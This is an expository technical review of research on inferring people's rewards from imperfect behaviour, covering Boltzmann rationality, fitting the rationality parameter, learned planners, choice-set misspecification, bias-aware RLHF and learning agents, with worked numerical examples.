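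In the random environments, every bias except prospect-style values had at least one strength at which 30 steps of biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than 30 steps of perfectly rational behaviour. Many other strengths revealed less, especially extreme ones. The kiosk example shows why, since short-sighted behaviour may reveal more about nearby rewards but nothing about distant ones.

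Chan and colleagues also prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be far more informative than optimal behaviour, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the reward gap. In their example, one option is worth a whole number of points between 1 and $n$, and the other is worth nothing. An optimal person always chooses the first option, whatever it is worth, but a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify its value exactly.

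The proof assumes that the system knows $\beta$ and the exact choice probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, the person takes an option worth 5 points 99.33% of the time and one worth 6 points 99.75% of the time. If the true value is 5, it takes an average of about 1,200 observed choices for the evidence to favour 5 over 6 by 20 to 1. The choices do carry extra information, but a robot with a handful of demonstrations couldn't use much of it.

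### Learning the planner from data

An analyst can only model the biases they know about. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the bias instead. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A model with only random noise can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

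Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both the bias and the reward without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the system knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They represent the person's planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for each action. Gradient descent can fit the person's behaviour by adjusting either the network or, with the network held fixed, the reward.

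If some rewards are known, the method trains the network on those tasks, then freezes it and searches for the rewards that best reproduce the person's behaviour in the other tasks. If none are known, it first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents and uses it to estimate each reward. It then adjusts the network and the reward estimates together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used random 14 × 14 mazes and six simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, and the others were a myopic planner, two hyperbolic discounters, and one planner each who overestimated and underestimated how likely the most probable outcome was. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The methods had 8,000 demonstrated policies, including 7,000 with known rewards for the method that needed them. The score is the reward that a machine earns by planning for the inferred reward, as a percentage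 of the maximum. Averaging the published results separately for demonstrators with and without noise gives:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, person assumed near-optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Exact planning, person assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% |

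Across all twelve demonstrators, learning the planner beat the Boltzmann network by about 10 percentage points when some rewards were known and by 7 when none were. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network is much larger than this gain, because with the optimal demonstrator exact planning earned 98% while the learned planners earned less than 90%.

The table supports this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. Five of those six were biased, yet an exact planner with the wrong model of them did better than a network that had learned their biases. When the demonstrators were noisy, the same exact planner earned half as much as the learned planners. The experiments didn't include an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise, so they don't show how learning compares with the usual choice model at its best.

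The initial training on optimal behaviour was essential. Without it, adjusting the network and the rewards together earned less than 3% of the maximum reward. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do after the maze walls had moved. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% for the version with the initial training. The network could evidently reproduce the behaviour using an internal code for the rewards that no other planner could use, so even accurate predictions in new mazes do not guarantee a usable reward.

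### Fitting β on tasks with a known reward

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues kept the Boltzmann formula and asked how much fitting $\beta$ helps. Choices alone can't separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward, so the researchers used calibration tasks, in which the experimenter assigns the reward. The system finds the $\beta$ that best explains the person's behaviour in those tasks, then uses it to infer unknown rewards.

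Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person giving feedback in a grid of coloured squares. The person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, which were used to fit $\beta$, and five more on an unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues then measured the machine's regret when it acted on the reward it inferred. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted $\beta$ led to much lower regret than the common default of 1, and did about as well as the true value.

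Overestimating $\beta$ did much more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by $\Delta$, the true reward has a likelihood of at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. For $\Delta = 1$, this bound is 0.37 if the system assumes $\beta = 1$, but 0.00005 if it assumes $\beta = 10$. A single mistake can therefore nearly eliminate the true reward from the posterior when $\beta$ is too high. When $\beta$ is too low, the posterior stays spread over many rewards, and the system hedges between them.

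Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating $\beta$ is safe because, if the person is optimal, the true reward always has the highest likelihood, whatever $\beta$ the system assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. If someone picks the best of three options worth 1, 0.9 and 0, then rewards of 1, 0 and 0 make that choice more likely than the true rewards do at any positive $\beta$. The argument for underestimating $\beta$ therefore depends on the bound for suboptimal choices and on the simulations. In the simulations, underestimation increased the squared error in the reward parameters but hardly affected regret.

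A low guess can also make a system ask the wrong questions. When people choose almost at random, a comparison between two well-chosen trajectories is more informative than a demonstration, because most of the possible movements in a demonstration reveal little. Demonstrations are more informative when people are consistent. In one simulation, the person was careless in demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$) and careful in comparisons ($\beta = 10$). A system that assumed $\beta = 1$ for both chose its questions badly, and using the correct values helped mainly because the system then chose better questions.

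Ghosal and colleagues then tested people whose errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula, using several of Chan and colleagues' biases. For demonstrations, fitting $\beta$ reduced regret under myopia and the extremal bias, but not under optimism. Even when fitting helped, regret often remained well above that of the correct bias model. With myopia and the extremal bias combined, average regret was 0.37 for the default $\beta$, 0.11 for the fitted $\beta$ and 0.05 for the correct model.

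In a study with seven people, each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The game was designed to make demonstrating hard. It ran at six steps a second, and the player's marker kept sliding if they didn't press a key. Ghosal and colleagues fitted $\beta$ on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. The fitted $\beta$ worked better than the default for demonstrations ($p = 0.02$) and when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons ($p = 0.0001$). For comparisons alone, the results did not differ significantly ($p = 0.34$), probably because people answered nearly all of them well.

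This is useful evidence because the participants made their own mix of mistakes. But the 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values are too small if the test treated every trial as independent. The calibration tasks also closely resembled the test tasks, which is the most favourable case for a fitted $\beta$.

### Why the results for fixed and fitted β agree

Chan and colleagues seem to show that Boltzmann rationality fails badly when people are biased, while Ghosal and colleagues seem to show that it works reasonably well. Much of the difference comes from $\beta$. Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10 rather than fitting it to the biased people. When Ghosal and colleagues raised their default from 1 to 5 for myopic people, inference got worse. When they lowered it to 0.5, the default came closer to the fitted value.

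The scores also differ, because log loss puts no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, whereas regret counts a mistake only if it changes what the machine does. In the kiosk example, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 0.1 reduces the log loss from 30 to 0.80, although the system still favours the wrong reward. Most of Chan and colleagues' biased people always took what looked best to them, while Ghosal and colleagues' people also made random errors, which a Boltzmann model can describe.

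According to both papers, the correct model of the bias works best. A lower $\beta$ makes each observation weaker evidence, but it doesn't change which reward the observation favours. If the person goes to the kiosk ten times, the system with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the probability of the true reward from 50% to 11%.

### Biases that a fitted β cannot absorb

A fitted $\beta$ can correct for a bias that shrinks or stretches all differences in value by the same factor. Suppose future rewards should count in full, but a person halves a reward's value for every step they have to wait, and chooses with $\beta = 1$. Two prizes worth 4 and 2 are both three steps away. The person values them at 0.5 and 0.25, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.25. The person therefore chooses exactly as someone who counts future rewards in full would with $\beta = 0.125$.

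If the smaller prize is instead one step away and the larger one is four steps away, the person values them at 1 and 0.25 and usually takes the smaller prize. No positive $\beta$ predicts that, because Boltzmann rationality always makes the better of two options the more likely choice. If the system calibrated $\beta$ on prizes that were equally far away, it will infer that the nearer prize is worth more. If it calibrated on prizes like these, the best fit is $\beta = 0$, and the system learns nothing from the choices. That is better than learning something false, but a system that modelled the person's myopia could learn from these choices.

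Optimism causes more trouble because the $\beta$ that best fits an optimistic person varies a good deal from one reward function to another, so a $\beta$ calibrated on one doesn't carry over to others. Ghosal and colleagues found little such variation under myopia. When optimism or pessimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model didn't fit the behaviour well under any reward function.

A close fit to behaviour doesn't show that the inferred reward is accurate either. When a simulated person discounted future rewards steeply ($\gamma = 0.1$), the Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour closely, but it did so about equally well with every candidate reward. In this case, fitting $\beta$ recovered the reward less well than using the correct model of myopia.

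For the same reason, a fitted $\beta$ can't correct for the other biases that make a worse option the most popular, such as misjudging the odds or favouring a path that has no near-copies. Fitting $\beta$ works best when a bias mainly makes people less consistent.

### Options the person did not have

A system can be right about how people choose but wrong about their options, as with the chair that blocked the way round the rug. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger plain packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely, one favouring the flashy packet by 2 points and the other favouring the plain one by 2. At $\beta = 1$,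 a single purchase raises the robot's probability for the first from 50% to 88%. It should stay at 50%, because the shopper noticed only one packet and so the purchase is no evidence of which they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids with lava and a goal worth 2 points. The person gave the best demonstration from their own set of options, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The researchers compared the reward the robot earned with what it would have earned if it had known the person's real options. The table shows the average loss over 24 cases of each kind; negative numbers are gains.

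| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds false options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds false options | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The last average is imprecise because a few very large losses, of up to 24.7, dominate it. These happen when the person's demonstration is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. For example, suppose both of the person's real routes were long and crossed a lot of lava, but the robot thinks they could have taken a short route that avoided it. The robot then infers that they like long routes and lava, and does the opposite of what they want.

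The first two rows cancel exactly. If the best option is in both sets, the person picks it whichever set they really have. Swapping the two sets therefore turns a loss into an equal gain, and random errors average to zero. Real errors are unlikely to be random in this way, because people overlook dull packets more often than flashy ones.

Freedman and colleagues also tested one realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although stopping short of it would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed the person had considered stopping short too, and lost 0.67 points as a result.

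They suggest that a robot should assume a large set of options, which makes the disastrous combination less likely. But a large set is also more likely to include good options that the person never noticed, as with the peanuts, and these errors cause an average loss of 0.23. Asking the person what they considered would be safer when possible.

### A separate β for each comparison or feature

One response to the limits of a single $\beta$ is to use several. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and a reward model learns from their preferences. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability $D$ that the preference reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison then gets

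$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(m - D)}},$$

where $m$ is the level of suspected bias at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls.

Unlike a single low $\beta$, this can reverse what the system infers. Suppose three out of four comparisons favour a biased answer, and let $d$ be the reward by which it exceeds the unbiased one. If $\beta_b$ and $\beta_u$ are the values for comparisons that favour the biased and the unbiased answer, the system chooses $d$ to maximise

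$$3\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_b d}} + \log\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_u d}}.$$

At $d = 0$ the slope is $(3\beta_b - \beta_u)/2$. The unbiased answer therefore gets the higher reward only if $\beta_u > 3\beta_b$, which is impossible when the two are equal.

The experiments fit this explanation. On a test set of 2,900 questions designed to provoke biases, an untrained model gave the unbiased answer 42% of the time. Training on labels that favoured the biased answer by three to one changed this rate to 2% with $\beta$ fixed at 1, and to 68% with varying $\beta$. When the labels favoured the biased answer by five to one, the rate with varying $\beta$ fell to 54%.

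However, Horter and colleagues constructed the biased labels themselves instead of collecting them from people, and used examples with known answers to tune $k$ and $m$. The method also depends on how well the judge can identify the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four types where the judge was close to guessing. The judge in effect supplies the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

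People may also attend to some aspects of a task more than others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the example is a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates so hard on keeping the cup upright that they pay little attention to a nearby laptop. Merker and colleagues give each feature $\phi_i$ its own rationality value:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

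The behaviour depends only on the products $\beta_i\theta_i$. If all features share a single $\beta$, we can at least learn how much one matters relative to another. We can't if each has its own $\beta_i$, because a person who doesn't care about the laptop behaves just like one who cares but forgot about it.

To resolve this, their method looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person which feature is uncertain and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. The method assumes a high $\beta_i$ for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low one in the original ones.

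Twelve people tested this with a real robot arm. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, demonstrations given after an explanation improved the result by 0.021 on average. Demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018, and those given after people watched the robot's mistakes made it worse by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find that feature itself.

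### People who are still learning

A fixed $\beta$, even one for each feature, also assumes that people don't improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops this assumption and studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like, such as a new user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

In one version, the paper assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, which means that their average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can learn which option is best by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. The total reward lost by following these guesses is at most 1 more than the person lost while learning. But the paper proves that no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. For example, someone who ends up watching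 only thrillers may like them slightly more than comedies or much more.

In the other version, the person chooses by Boltzmann rationality from their current estimates, which approach the true rewards over time. The person keeps making mistakes, and how often they do depends on how far apart the rewards are, so the observer can recover the rewards by applying the Boltzmann formula to the person's average choice frequencies. The observer must know $\beta$, and must also know the sum of the rewards because adding the same amount to all of them wouldn't change the choice probabilities.

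Suppose a person with $\beta = 1$ picks evenly between thrillers and comedies for 100 evenings, then picks thrillers 80% of the time for the next 900. Over the whole period they choose thrillers 77% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1.21 instead of the true 1.39. The early evenings count for less as more choices come in, so the estimate approaches the true gap. If the person instead becomes more careful with practice, so that $\beta$ rises, the same method will wrongly infer a stronger preference from their growing consistency.
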